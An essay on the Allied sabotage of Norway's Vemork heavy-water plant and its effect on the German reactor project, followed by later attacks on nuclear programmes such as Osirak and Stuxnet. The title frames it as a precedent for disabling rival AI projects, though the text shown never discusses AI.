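# The Vemork heavy-water sabotage as a precedent for disabling rival AI projects

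## The attacks on Norway's heavy water, 1940 to 1944

The Vemork heavy-water sabotage was a series of Allied attacks on a factory near Rjukan, in the mountains of southern Norway, and on a shipment of its heavy water. The attacks ran from November 1942 to February 1944, during the German occupation. Norsk Hydro owned the factory, which before the war was the only one in the world that produced heavy water in industrial quantities. German physicists wanted heavy water for a nuclear reactor, and the British and American governments feared that a reactor would lead to an atomic bomb.

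*The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) collects papers by the historian Ole Kristian Grimnes; Joachim Rønneberg, who led the best known of the raids; and the French nuclear scientist Bertrand Goldschmidt. Grimnes suggests that the operations may count as the first attempt to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by military action. They are certainly an early case of preventive sabotage, or damaging a rival's project before it yields a dangerous capability. The idea has returned in debates over whether states might disable one another's artificial-intelligence projects. How well the comparison holds depends a good deal on the details, starting with what heavy water is for.

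### Heavy water, reactors and plutonium

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and, on average, about two and a half new neutrons. If enough of these split other nuclei, they create a chain reaction. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself.

Natural uranium makes this difficult. Its rare form, uranium-235, splits easily, but uranium-238 is 139 times as abundant and captures neutrons within a certain range of energies. A moderator is a material whose light atoms slow neutrons below that range through collisions, which leaves more of them to split uranium-235. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to be the moderator, but heavy water absorbs very few. Its hydrogen is deuterium, a form that already has an extra neutron in its nucleus. Very pure graphite also works, and the Americans used it, but the German project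 settled on heavy water.

The uranium-238 in a running reactor still captures some neutrons, which turns it into plutonium. In 1941 the American chemist Glenn Seaborg isolated plutonium and found that it splits even better than uranium-235. So a country with a working reactor can take the plutonium route to a bomb, extracting the plutonium the reactor produces instead of enriching uranium. In Germany the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had seen the same possibility, as he recalled in an interview included in the American television documentary *Hitler's Sunken Secret* (NOVA, 2005).

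In December 1940 Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, two physicists who had fled from France to Cambridge, tested a mixture of uranium and about 180 kg of heavy water. For each neutron they put in, they got about 1.05 back. That was enough in principle for a chain reaction, but their small apparatus lost too many neutrons through its surface. They estimated that a critical reactor would need 3 to 6 tons of heavy water. Werner Heisenberg and Robert Döpel did a similar experiment in Leipzig in May 1942, using 140 kg of heavy water from Norway, and estimated that a reactor would need about 5 tons.

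### How Vemork came to make it

A ton of ordinary water contains no more than 150 grams of heavy water. One way to extract it is electrolysis, in which an electric current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Heavy water is slightly harder to split, so the water left in the cell becomes slightly richer in it. After enough repetitions, the remaining water is almost pure heavy water. The method takes so much electricity that hardly anyone would have built a large plant just to make heavy water.

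Norsk Hydro needed hydrogen to make fertilizer. German firms obtained theirs from coal, but Norway had little coal and the cheapest hydroelectric power in Europe, so the company made hydrogen by electrolysing water. By 1929 it had built the world's largest water-electrolysis plant at Vemork. In 1934, before anyone knew that uranium could be split, it installed a small unit in the cellar to concentrate the heavy water that came as a by-product, which it sold to scientists. By the time nuclear research needed heavy water, Vemork's supply was a chokepoint, an input that a project needs, gets from very few places and cannot quickly replace.

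Before the war the plant made about 10 kg a month. The Germans ordered a fivefold increase barely a month after invading in April 1940, according to the Norwegian Industrial Workers Museum's *Four high-risk operations*. The physicist and historian Per Dahl told NOVA that they doubled the number of high-concentration cells from nine to 18 and by 1942 wanted a tenfold increase. Norsk Hydro's *The heroes of Telemark* puts output at 100 kg a month by the start of 1942. Some accounts give 5 kg a day for that year, or about 150 kg a month. Others give the plant a capacity of 1.2 tonnes a year from the outset, which is hard to reconcile with 10 kg a month. The company's figure seems the safest. At that rate 5 tons would have taken more than four years, which helps explain why the Germans kept asking for more. Norsk Hydro's managers protested, and early in 1943 the Germans arrested the managing director,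 Bjarne Eriksen, and sent him to a concentration camp.

### The French loan of 1940

France made the first move against the German supply, and it used no explosives. In January 1940 the German chemical combine IG Farben, a shareholder in Norsk Hydro, ordered 25 kg of heavy water, offered to buy the entire stock and asked about increasing production tenfold. IG Farben would not explain what the heavy water was for, and Norsk Hydro turned it down. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot heard of the request and persuaded his government to act. It sent Jacques Allier, an executive of the Paris bank that controlled most of Norsk Hydro's shares.

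Allier expected to negotiate, but the general manager, Axel Aubert, lent him all 185.5 kg free of charge. Aubert remarked that the Germans would shoot him for it if France lost the war. Allier's party pretended to load the cans onto a flight to Amsterdam and took them to Scotland on other planes. German fighters forced the Amsterdam plane down at Hamburg, where a search found nothing. The heavy water reached Paris on 18 March, three weeks before Germany invaded Norway. In June, Halban and Kowarski took it to England, where they used it for the Cambridge experiment.

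Nobody died, and Germany lost access to practically the whole world stock of heavy water. But that stock was only about a twenty-fifth of what a reactor needed, and the plant was still in place, so production was what mattered from then on.

### Grouse and Freshman, autumn 1942

Much of what the British knew about that production came from Leif Tronstad, a chemistry professor who had helped to design the heavy-water plant. He escaped to England in the autumn of 1941 and worked closely with British intelligence and the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British wartime body for sabotage in occupied countries. At the end of March 1942 the British sent back a local man, Einar Skinnarland, to report from the Rjukan area. In April or May the British decided to halt production. Grimnes stresses that when they decided this, they knew a great deal about Vemork but almost nothing about the research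 in Germany that its heavy water was meant for.

In 1942, British planners decided against bombing the plant because crews would have struggled to find it at night and the raid would have killed many Norwegians. They chose instead to land soldiers by glider.

An advance party of four Norwegians, code-named Grouse, parachuted onto Hardangervidda, the mountain plateau above Rjukan, on 18 October 1942. Claus Helberg, one of the four, wrote in *The Vemork Action* (1947) that only the leader knew the real assignment until they were on the ground, and that they had landed in the wrong place. They needed more than 14 days for a distance that a good skier on good snow covers in a day or so, because each man had to carry over 30 kg and then walk back for a second load.

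Operation Freshman followed on 19 November. Two Halifax bombers left Scotland, each towing a glider with 17 men aboard. No one had tried to tow a glider that far at night, about 400 miles. According to *Audacious Raids* (Desplat, 2020), a talk based on SOE's files at the British National Archives, planners thought 12 to 15 men could destroy the plant but doubled the force as insurance. Doubling the force did not protect the mission from the weather. Cloud hid the landing lights, ice formed on the tow lines, and both gliders and one of the bombers crashed in Norway. All 34 men in the gliders and the seven in the lost bomber died. By the Norwegian Industrial Workers Museum's count, 23 of the 41 survived the crashes and the Germans then killed them as prisoners.

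The failure also revealed the target, because the Germans found maps and information pointing to Vemork in one of the gliders. They searched every house in Rjukan and arrested many people, including Skinnarland's brother, who had been supplying Grouse with food and news. Helberg writes that over the winter they replaced the Austrian guards with Germans, doubled the sentries, laid mines and installed floodlights. The four men on the plateau stayed hidden and kept transmitting. They lived for two weeks on oats, margarine, sugar and boiled moss, and after Christmas almost entirely on reindeer.

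### Gunnerside, February 1943

SOE's second attempt was smaller. Six Norwegians led by Rønneberg, code-named Gunnerside, parachuted onto the plateau in mid-February, again in the wrong place. They sat out a storm for several days and joined the Grouse men on 23 February.

Accounts of the raid give its strength as nine, ten or eleven, depending on who is counted. The two parties, of six and four men, made ten. Nine went to the plant, because the radio operator, Knut Haugland, went into hiding with his set so that he could report to London whatever happened. Rønneberg's total of eleven for everyone involved presumably adds Skinnarland.

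Their target was a row of 18 cells in the cellar of a seven-storey concrete building, 100 metres long and 25 wide. The building stood on a ledge above a gorge, and sentries guarded the suspension bridge that led to it. Rønneberg had never been to Vemork but could draw its roads and buildings from memory. Contacts at Norsk Hydro had supplied the size of the garrison (some 20 soldiers), the position of the alarm button on the bridge and the layout of the mines, which did not cover the railway entrance. The men had trained in Britain on wooden models of the cells, with charges and fuses cut to size beforehand. Tronstad had told them where to find the lavatory key in case they had to lock up a guard.

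Local contacts wrongly said that nobody could cross the gorge, and advised the party to mingle with the workers arriving for the night shift and overpower the sentries on the bridge. Rønneberg refused, arguing that any Norwegians who saw the Germans die there "will be shot the next morning". Helberg went down in daylight to look and found a way across the river ice and up the other side. Rønneberg says this raised the party's estimate of its chances from 80 per cent to between 90 and 95.

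They set out on the evening of 27 February, crossed the gorge and followed the railway track to the fence. After the midnight change of guard they gave the off-duty sentries half an hour to fall asleep. One group then covered the German barracks while the other looked for a way into the cellar. The doors were locked. Two men found the cable tunnel that the plan had named as a fallback, and the rest of their group, who had lost sight of them, broke a window. The charges weighed about 4.5 kg. Rønneberg swapped the two-minute fuses for 30-second ones so that he would be sure to hear the explosion. He sent the Norwegian workman on duty upstairs to safety. The explosion wrecked the cells, and about 500 kg of heavy water ran down the drain. A German came out with a torch, looked around and went back in.

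No one on either side died. Five of the men skied to Sweden in 18 days, and the others scattered in Norway for further work. All of them had worn British uniforms, and they left a British sub-machine gun behind, so that the Germans would blame Britain and spare the local population. This seems to have worked at least in part. Desplat reports that the German commander in Norway, General von Falkenhorst, visited the plant and at once attributed the attack to men from Britain.

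The raid did less lasting damage than it first appeared. Grimnes estimates that repairs took a month and a half to two months and that five months of production were lost, while the estimate at the time was that the plant would be out of action for eight to 12 months. His figures fit the SOE files, which show that production had resumed by August 1943. Production probably took longer to recover than the equipment because rebuilt cells yield no concentrated heavy water until enriched water has passed through all the earlier stages. Germany had also already received some of the heavy water produced under its supervision, including the 140 kg in Leipzig, so a wartime report from Stockholm, quoted by Desplat, was wrong to say that the raid had destroyed all of it.

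### The bombing of November 1943

The plant was running again and much better guarded, so SOE judged another ground attack too risky. Bombing was the obvious alternative, but the deputy chief of the British air staff doubted it would work because the plant was small, hills ruled out a low approach, and the equipment that mattered was in a basement. The Americans pressed for a bombing raid anyway. No one informed or consulted the Norwegian government in London.

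On 16 November 1943, in daylight, 173 American B-17 and B-24 bombers attacked Vemork and Rjukan. More than 700 bombs fell on Vemork, and about 18 of them hit the plant. The American Air Museum's *VIII Bomber Command 131* records 355.5 tons, equivalent to 711 thousand-pound bombs. Other bombers dropped more than 70 tons on the fertilizer works down the valley. The raid damaged the power station and the hydrogen factory but hardly touched the heavy-water unit in the cellar. About 60 kg of heavy water was lost, compared with the 500 kg that nine men had poured away in February.

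One bomb hit a new air-raid shelter at Vemork. Grimnes counts 21 Norwegians killed, and the Norwegian Industrial Workers Museum counts 22. Many of the dead were women and children. The Norwegian government protested strongly.

Yet this attack ended production, even though it left the cells more or less intact. According to a memoir by the saboteur Knut Haukelid, quoted in Physics Today's *Notes on the history of nuclear physics*, Norsk Hydro's managers persuaded the Germans that there was no point in making more heavy water even if they rebuilt. The Germans gave up on the site and decided to move the equipment and the remaining stock to Germany. The men on the plateau were wrong when they radioed London at the end of the month that Vemork was completely destroyed.

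### The ferry, February 1944

At the end of January 1944 Tronstad asked Skinnarland by telegram whether the report of a shipment to Germany was true and whether he could prevent it. Tyson reproduces the exchange in *See the Spy Messages*. The only trained saboteur nearby was Haukelid, a member of Gunnerside who had stayed behind. The plant was heavily guarded, but the barrels had to travel by rail to Lake Tinn and cross it on a train ferry, the *Hydro*, which also carried ordinary passengers.

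Kjell Nielsen, the plant's transport engineer and one of the resistance's best contacts there, thought the Germans would get too little usable heavy water from the shipment to justify the reprisals for sinking the ferry, according to the American broadcaster PBS's notes to the telegrams. Three days before the operation, Haukelid had Skinnarland telegraph London: "Doubt whether the effect of the operation is worth the reprisals". The saboteurs added that they could not judge the operation's importance themselves and wanted an answer that evening if possible. London replied that it had considered the matter, thought it "very important to destroy the heavy water", and hoped this could be done without too much misfortune. The planners had expected Norwegians to die, both on the ferry and in reprisals, and according to PBS, they considered these deaths regrettable but necessary. Decades later,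 Knut Lier-Hansen, one of the saboteurs, remembered the order as "regardless of the loss of life", a blunter but reasonably fair summary of the telegram.

The saboteurs could not warn the passengers without giving the operation away, but they tried to limit civilian deaths. Nielsen delayed preparing the cargo by a day so that it would travel on a Sunday, when fewer people took the ferry. Haukelid timed the charge to go off where the lake was too deep for the Germans to recover the barrels but the shore was near enough for rescue. According to PBS, Tronstad also suggested leaving British belongings behind to steer suspicion away from the local people.

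On the night of 19 February, Haukelid, Lier-Hansen and Rolf Sørlie boarded the ferry. A watchman caught them but let them go after Lier-Hansen told him a cover story. Haukelid and Sørlie then spent two hours in the bilge laying about 8 kg of plastic explosive in a ring, with alarm clocks as timers. Another watchman took over in the morning and died when the ferry sank.

The *Hydro* left behind schedule on 20 February and sank in some 430 metres of water. The SOE files put the sinking at 10:30, while the Norwegian Industrial Workers Museum says the charges went off just before 11:00. Survivors remembered a late-morning crossing, so retellings that have the ferry leaving around midnight cannot be right. The museum counts 53 passengers and crew aboard, of whom 18 died, including 14 Norwegian civilians and four German soldiers. The cargo, most of it very dilute, contained the equivalent of about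 half a ton of pure heavy water.

Some barrels floated, and the Germans probably recovered them. The Germans sent two smaller loads, totalling 120 litres, in March and the dismantled equipment in August.

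## How much the attacks delayed the German project

Popular accounts of Vemork often make three claims together: that the attacks cut Germany's supply of heavy water, that they kept German physicists from getting a reactor to work, and that they prevented a German bomb. The evidence for the first claim is good, and there is a reasonable case for the second. The claim about the bomb made the raids famous, but very little evidence supports it. Scientific American, in *Operation Gunnerside*, even suggested that the setback at Vemork "may very well have prevented a German victory".

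The strongest testimony that the attacks mattered comes from Kurt Diebner, the physicist who ran the German army's nuclear research section and competed with Heisenberg for materials. In a postwar interview, he said that Germany's stock of heavy water hardly increased right up to the end of the war, and he called the loss of Norwegian production "the main factor in our failure to achieve a self-sustaining atomic reactor". Diebner knew the stocks as well as anyone, but he was explaining the failure to build a reactor, not a bomb.

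*A daring raid*, Physics World's review of Neal Bascomb's popular history *The Winter Fortress* (2016), says the book makes clear that the early 1943 raid had a limited effect. Although Bascomb told National Geographic (2016) that by 1942 the Allied and German projects were "in essence, in the same place", which would suggest a decisive raid, the review points out that the German project was short of money and full of internal disputes.

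### How much heavy water Germany lost

Jomar Brun, who had headed the hydrogen plant at Vemork, calculated that Germany received about 2.5 tonnes of heavy water from Norway and might have received twice as much without the attacks. Grimnes accepts this figure in his paper for Njølstad and colleagues.

The separate losses fit Brun's missing 2.5 tonnes fairly well. Gunnerside poured away about half a tonne and stopped production for five months, which at 100 kg a month comes to another half-tonne. These losses probably overlap, because the Germans had to spend part of the five months refilling the cells, so the raid deprived them of between half a tonne and a tonne. The bombing destroyed only 60 kg, and about half a tonne sank with the ferry. Together, these losses come to 1.1 to 1.6 tonnes. The rest of the 2.5 tonnes is presumably heavy water that Vemork never made, because the Germans gave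 up production after the bombing.

The ferry carried about 15 tonnes of liquid, but on average only about 3 per cent of it was heavy water, and most of the barrels had a lower concentration than that. The Germans guarded the cargo so lightly that London suspected a trick and asked the saboteurs to make sure that the barrels were not dummies.

For NOVA's 2005 documentary, underwater archaeologists used a remotely operated vehicle to locate nine barrels on and around the wreck. They raised one for testing that still had its number, 26, on the end. Vemork's electrolysis used potassium hydroxide, which is strongly alkaline, so the physicist Dave Wark could measure the liquid's pH to check whether lake water had leaked in. The lake had a pH of about 9 and the liquid about 14, which meant that the barrel had stayed sealed for 60 years. At Imperial College London, Wark and his colleagues then compared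 the liquid's infrared spectrum with those of samples of known heavy-water concentration. They found 1.1 per cent heavy water, give or take 0.2, which was consistent with the 1 per cent on Norsk Hydro's shipping list for barrel 26.

Although one barrel can't confirm the contents of the whole shipment, the match is good evidence that the cargo was genuine and that the list is reliable. Per Dahl took his figure of half a tonne from this list. He thinks a German reactor would have needed about ten times as much.

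### How close the last reactor came

German physicists went on with reactor experiments until the last weeks of the war. In April 1945 Heisenberg's group, which had left Berlin to escape the bombing, assembled its last experimental reactor, B8, in a former beer cellar in Haigerloch, a small town in south-west Germany. The group hung 664 five-centimetre cubes of uranium on aluminium wires in about 1,400 litres (a little over 1.5 tonnes) of heavy water. A graphite jacket reflected some of the escaping neutrons back, but the reactor did not go critical.

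The effective multiplication factor, k, measures how close a reactor is to critical. It is the average number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction for each neutron in the generation before. A critical reactor has a k of 1. Below that, the reaction dies out unless an outside source keeps supplying neutrons.

For years the usual figure for k at Haigerloch was about 0.85, which came from Heisenberg's report of a "multiplication" of 6.7. If that number means the total neutrons produced for each neutron from the source, it equals 1/(1 − k), which gives k = 0.85. Park, Zhao and colleagues, in *Nuclear Forensics of the B8*, found from his definition that he had compared neutron counts at two places in the apparatus, so the formula does not apply. Their simulation gives 0.938. Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8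 nuclear reactor of 1945*, got 0.952 with different software. Park (2022), in *New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg's B-VIII Reactor*, slides from his student days, got 0.958.

All of these sound like near misses, and Heisenberg described the experiment as one. He wrote in 1947 that a relatively small amount of extra uranium would probably have been enough, and in 1948 that the reactor's volume needed to increase by "not quite half". He got the second figure by treating the cylindrical reactor as a sphere with a radius of 71 cm and estimating that it would go critical at 80 cm.

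The simulations do not support his claim. B8 lost about 16 per cent of its neutrons through leakage and absorption in the reflector, and the main remedy is a bigger core, which takes far more material. The cubes were also too close together for the heavy water between them to slow the neutrons properly. Park, Zhao and colleagues' design that needed the least heavy water reached k = 1 with 1,500 cubes and 3,390 litres, well over twice what Heisenberg had of each.

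Wiesenmüller and colleagues think he already had enough uranium and lacked only heavy water, of which their design needs about 3,170 litres. But they assumed the heavy water was pure, whereas an American chemist who tested samples from Haigerloch in 1947 measured 96.8 per cent purity, so they probably underestimated how much uranium he needed. The two studies nearly agree on the amount of heavy water required.

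| | Heavy water (litres) | Approximate weight (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| In the Haigerloch reactor | 1,400 | 1.5 |
| Germany's total supply, at Haigerloch's purity | 2,643 | 2.9 |
| Least needed, by Park, Zhao and colleagues' simulation | 3,390 | 3.8 |
| American heavy-water reactor of 1944 | 5,678 | 6.3 |

The wartime estimate of 5 tonnes of heavy water therefore looks sensible for a practical reactor, though a perfect design could have worked with less.

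Park's slides show that the Haigerloch reactor would not have gone critical even with the 470 uranium cubes held by Diebner's group. Simply hanging these in the tank would have lowered k from 0.958 to 0.951, because the extra uranium would have taken the place of heavy water. The best arrangement of all 1,134 cubes reached only 0.968 with the 1,500 litres of heavy water that Park assumed were available. That arrangement needed 2,509 litres to go critical.

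Karl Wirtz, who designed B8 with Heisenberg, made the stronger claim after the war that the Germans could have built a critical reactor if they had combined all their uranium and heavy water. Germany's total supply of 2,643 litres of heavy water would have been just enough according to Park's 2022 model, but about 750 litres short according to the later one, which uses more complete specifications. I put more weight on the later study, and by its figures Wirtz was narrowly wrong.

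The missing 750 litres weigh about 0.8 tonnes, which is less than Germany lost to the attacks even on the lowest estimate. So Diebner was probably right about the quantities. Without the attacks, Germany could have had enough heavy water for a small critical reactor some time in 1944. But its physicists would also have had to pool the heavy water, and they divided it between rival groups. According to Grimnes, the low priority of the work and the Allied bombing of German cities also contributed to their failure.

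### Why Germany had no other moderator

The Germans depended on heavy water only because they had ruled out graphite, which the Americans used for the first critical reactor in 1942. The usual explanation is that the physicist Walther Bothe made a mistake. In January 1941 he and Peter Jensen sent neutrons through a sphere of graphite bricks from Siemens, the purest that German industry made in quantity, and measured how far the neutrons travelled. From this they calculated that the graphite's absorption cross-section, a measure of how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron, was 9.2 millibarns. They then burned some of the graphite, measured the ash and concluded that impurities accounted for only 1.7 millibarns. That left 7.5 for carbon itself, when Heisenberg had predicted about 3, and Bothe decided that carbon was hardly usable.

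Heisenberg later blamed Bothe, saying that air between the bricks had spoiled the measurement. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) tested this with a modern simulation in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. Just 1 per cent of air would have raised the result to 17.7 millibarns, so gaps cannot have mattered much. The true value for the Siemens graphite was about 7.7 millibarns. Most of Bothe's error came from a wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, and Enrico Fermi's team in America used the same figure.

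Bothe was wrong about the cause of the absorption he measured. Pure carbon accounts for only about 3.2 millibarns, and much of the rest came from boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Some of the boron escapes when graphite burns, so it did not appear in his ash, but chemists did not understand this until the 1950s. A few months after Bothe's measurement, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron, at about seven parts per million. His figure agrees with the simulation to within 1 per cent.

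That made graphite a problem of supply. Heating graphite to 3,000°C drives off many impurities but not boron. The Americans had petroleum coke from Pennsylvania that contained unusually little boron. Siemens relied on imported American coke until January 1940, then had to use worse materials. By this account, the Germans were right to reject the graphite they had, whatever Bothe thought was wrong with it. In February 1942 the army's own report on the project said that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

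Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, disagree. They cite a 1947 letter from Siemens telling Heisenberg that it could have made purer graphite. They also cite the reactor expert Lothar Koester, who argued in 1980 that a larger pile would have worked even with Bothe's figure. The letter is weak evidence, since Siemens may have meant the heat treatment that leaves the boron behind. Koester's point is harder to dismiss, although a larger pile would have needed more uranium too. Neither side's evidence supports the old story that the Germans came to depend on Vemork's heavy water because of one bad measurement.

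The Germans had at least one other option for a moderator, which was dry ice. In spring 1940 the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of it. According to Popp and de Klerk, a recent calculation shows that 12 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide would have made the assembly critical, but Diebner and Heisenberg sent him 185 kg. Dry ice is no use in a reactor that produces heat, so the experiment could not have led to plutonium, but it might have demonstrated a chain reaction without heavy water years before Haigerloch.

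### The decision of 1942

By the time the first saboteurs landed in Norway, Germany had decided not to try to build a bomb during the war. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the army's head of research called a meeting about concentrating on weapons that could be ready within about nine months. The nuclear project could not meet that deadline, and in 1942 the army handed it over to civilian research bodies. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the physicists and concluded that they would not have a bomb in time. He wrote in his memoirs that he dropped the idea by that autumn, after the physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years.

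The historian Mark Walker told NOVA that early in 1942 American and German scientists both advised their governments that a bomb was possible but would take several years. The Americans expected a long war and went ahead. German officials believed they would either win quickly or lose, so a bomb would come too late to help. Freshman and Gunnerside came later, so neither can have influenced the German decision, and Grimnes concludes that the supply of Norwegian heavy water played no part in it.

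Popp and de Klerk estimate that the remaining project employed fewer than 100 people and cost about 10 million Reichsmarks over the whole war, roughly a thousandth of what the Americans spent. The plutonium route was still only theoretical, and German scientists never made even a trace of plutonium to study. NOVA estimates that a bomb would have required the plutonium from ten or more reactors.

Nobody in the German project was building a bomb, and historians still disagree about how well its scientists understood how one would work. Popp and de Klerk argue that Heisenberg imagined a bomb as a reactor running out of control and that nobody in the project had grasped the need for fast neutrons. Walker argues in *Bombe oder Reaktor* that Heisenberg clearly distinguished a reactor from uranium-235, which he saw as a potential explosive.

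Popp and de Klerk go further, arguing that the scientists, and perhaps the army, deliberately held back. They point out that the experiments had no control rods or radiation shielding, and that Germany shipped in 370 tonnes of uranium oxide from Belgium but used none of it for research. In their view, Heisenberg feared that a visible success would lead politicians to demand a bomb. If they are right, the attacks delayed a project whose scientists were already holding back. But their evidence is mainly what the scientists left undone, along with what the scientists said after the war, when they had a strong motive to claim they had held back. Rivalry and a shortage of staff could explain many of the same omissions. Heisenberg's group also moved its uranium and heavy water across Germany for one last experiment while the country was collapsing, which does not suggest reluctance to make progress.

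If their argument is right, the attacks might have mattered for a bomb, because a critical reactor in 1944 could have impressed Hitler's government enough to revive the idea. But if the physicists' estimate of three or four years was anywhere near right, even a crash programme would have come much too late.

### What the Allies knew

British intelligence knew very little about the German nuclear project. In early 1942 it began a special effort to learn more, but by May it could confirm only that the research was continuing. But the Germans were plainly trying to increase heavy-water production at Vemork, and nuclear research was the only likely reason.

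Without good information about the German project, the Allies assumed that German scientists might be working towards a bomb because their own were. Refugee physicists in America were among the most worried, because they knew how able their former colleagues were. Eugene Wigner warned that Germany might have six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942.

From the spring of 1943 better reports reached London, and the British came to believe that the Germans did not expect a weapon in time for the war. They attacked the heavy water anyway, apparently because they did not want to risk being wrong. Njølstad writes in his introduction that the operations relieved Allied fears "for good". That seems too strong, since in November 1944 intelligence analysts still found it "extremely difficult to form a definite opinion" on the urgency and purpose of the German work. Dahl calls the Allies surprisingly uninformed.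 Wark calls their ignorance a critical intelligence failure, because German scientists were talking about their research to journalists in cafés.

Better intelligence might have made the raids unnecessary, but the men who ordered Gunnerside had to act on what they knew. They could not rule out a German bomb, which might have decided the war, and they could strike at a material the project needed by risking about ten men. Even a fairly small chance of a bomb justified that risk. The raid achieved little against the bomb because of a decision in Berlin, but the planners knew nothing about that decision, so the result does not make their choice a bad one.

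The same reasoning is much harder to apply to the attack on the ferry. By February 1944 the British were less worried about a German bomb, yet they went ahead even though they expected civilian deaths and the saboteurs had doubts.

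## Later attacks on nuclear programmes, from Osirak to Stuxnet and Iran

States have attacked nuclear facilities more than a dozen times, starting with the failed glider landing of November 1942. Scholars can therefore compare Vemork with other cases and ask how much time such attacks gain.

### When states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. It includes wartime attacks, so the Allied operations against German facilities count. Fuhrmann's list of cases in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* begins with Norsk Hydro's plant.

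The attacks that governments considered but never carried out were just as varied. In the early 1960s, John F. Kennedy's advisers discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear plants and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs, an option much closer to the Norwegian raids. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are more likely to attack nuclear programmes, or consider it, when they have already fought the target, when the target is highly autocratic and when the two countries' foreign-policy interests diverge. Vemork is a weak test of this pattern because Britain was already at war with Germany. Most of the other attacks also took place during wars. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two in peacetime, Israel's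 raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. Israel's bombing of Iran in 2025 counts against that forecast, but it fits their finding about earlier conflict, since the two countries had exchanged direct missile strikes the year before.

Their result on deterrence is harder to accept as it stands. In a working paper for the same project, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter states. Yet in Fuhrmann's case histories, such fears did restrain several leaders. American officials left Chinese and North Korean sites alone partly because they expected the military consequences to be too serious. Indian officials worried that "the international community would condemn us". George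 W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback", and Israel then bombed it alone. Fear of the consequences evidently decides some cases, even if no pattern appears across a small set of them.

Fuhrmann and Kreps argue that whether an attack works depends on what the attacker knows and how widely the target has spread its facilities. Israel could cripple the Iraqi and Syrian projects because each depended on one site. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States did not know about some of Iraq's nuclear plants, and many of its bombs missed the ones it did know about. Vemork was an unusually good target by these standards because there was only one plant and a man who had helped design it was advising the saboteurs.

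### Osirak

Osirak was a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied and international inspectors monitored. Iranian jets slightly damaged it in September 1980. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several nuclear bombs and used them against Israel.

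Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 American invasion suggest that Begin had misjudged the programme. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer used them to argue that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one because of it. Iraqi scientists had wanted the reactor for experience, which they might later have applied to a larger reactor better suited to making plutonium. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises her evidence and describes the earlier programme as drifting. After the raid, Saddam increased the number of scientists and the funding tenfold, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb.

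The raid closed off the plutonium route. France, Iraq's main supplier, refused further help, and the Iraqis had to turn to enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult. Israel gained time, but it also gave Iraq a stronger reason to build a uranium bomb. There is good evidence that the programme grew after 1981, and it continued until the war over Kuwait stopped it. It is less certain that Iraq would have had no weapons programme if Israel had left Osirak alone, since Saddam was already fighting Iran and might have wanted a bomb anyway.

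Nothing similar happened in Germany, where the nuclear project stayed small until the end of the war. Germany was fighting for survival and could not spend a decade on a secret programme, so its limited response to Vemork is a poor guide to what a country at peace would do.

Braut-Hegghammer offers a more general explanation in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). Excluding attacks made as part of a wider bombing war, she counts arguably only three on nuclear infrastructure: Vemork, Osirak and the unfinished Syrian reactor. She suggests that a country with little nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding costs too much. Syria, for example, bulldozed the ruins and did not rebuild. A country that can already make its own nuclear fuel loses less time and may become more determined to have a bomb, and her example of this risk was Iran. She presents this explanation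 as a plausible hypothesis, and three cases can hardly support more than that.

### Stuxnet

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the uranium-235. By 2009 it had installed about 9,000 at Natanz, and roughly half were in use. American officials feared that the plant would lead to a bomb, and Israel was pressing for an air strike. George W. Bush reportedly asked for a third option besides backing an Israeli attack or relying on talks (Aanonsen 2025, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*). The result was Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel developed over several years.

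Stuxnet got into the control systems at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke. It showed the operators old recordings of normal readings, so the managers blamed human error. The Iranians may have spent months looking for faults in their own machines and staff, whereas the Germans at Vemork knew within minutes that the plant had been sabotaged.

The usual estimate of the damage comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) noted that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of this model often broke, but not usually in such numbers, and they reasoned that Stuxnet could have been the cause. They called their assessment preliminary, but later writers often leave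 out this caution. Aanonsen, for example, cites their work but says that Stuxnet destroyed "over a thousand" centrifuges.

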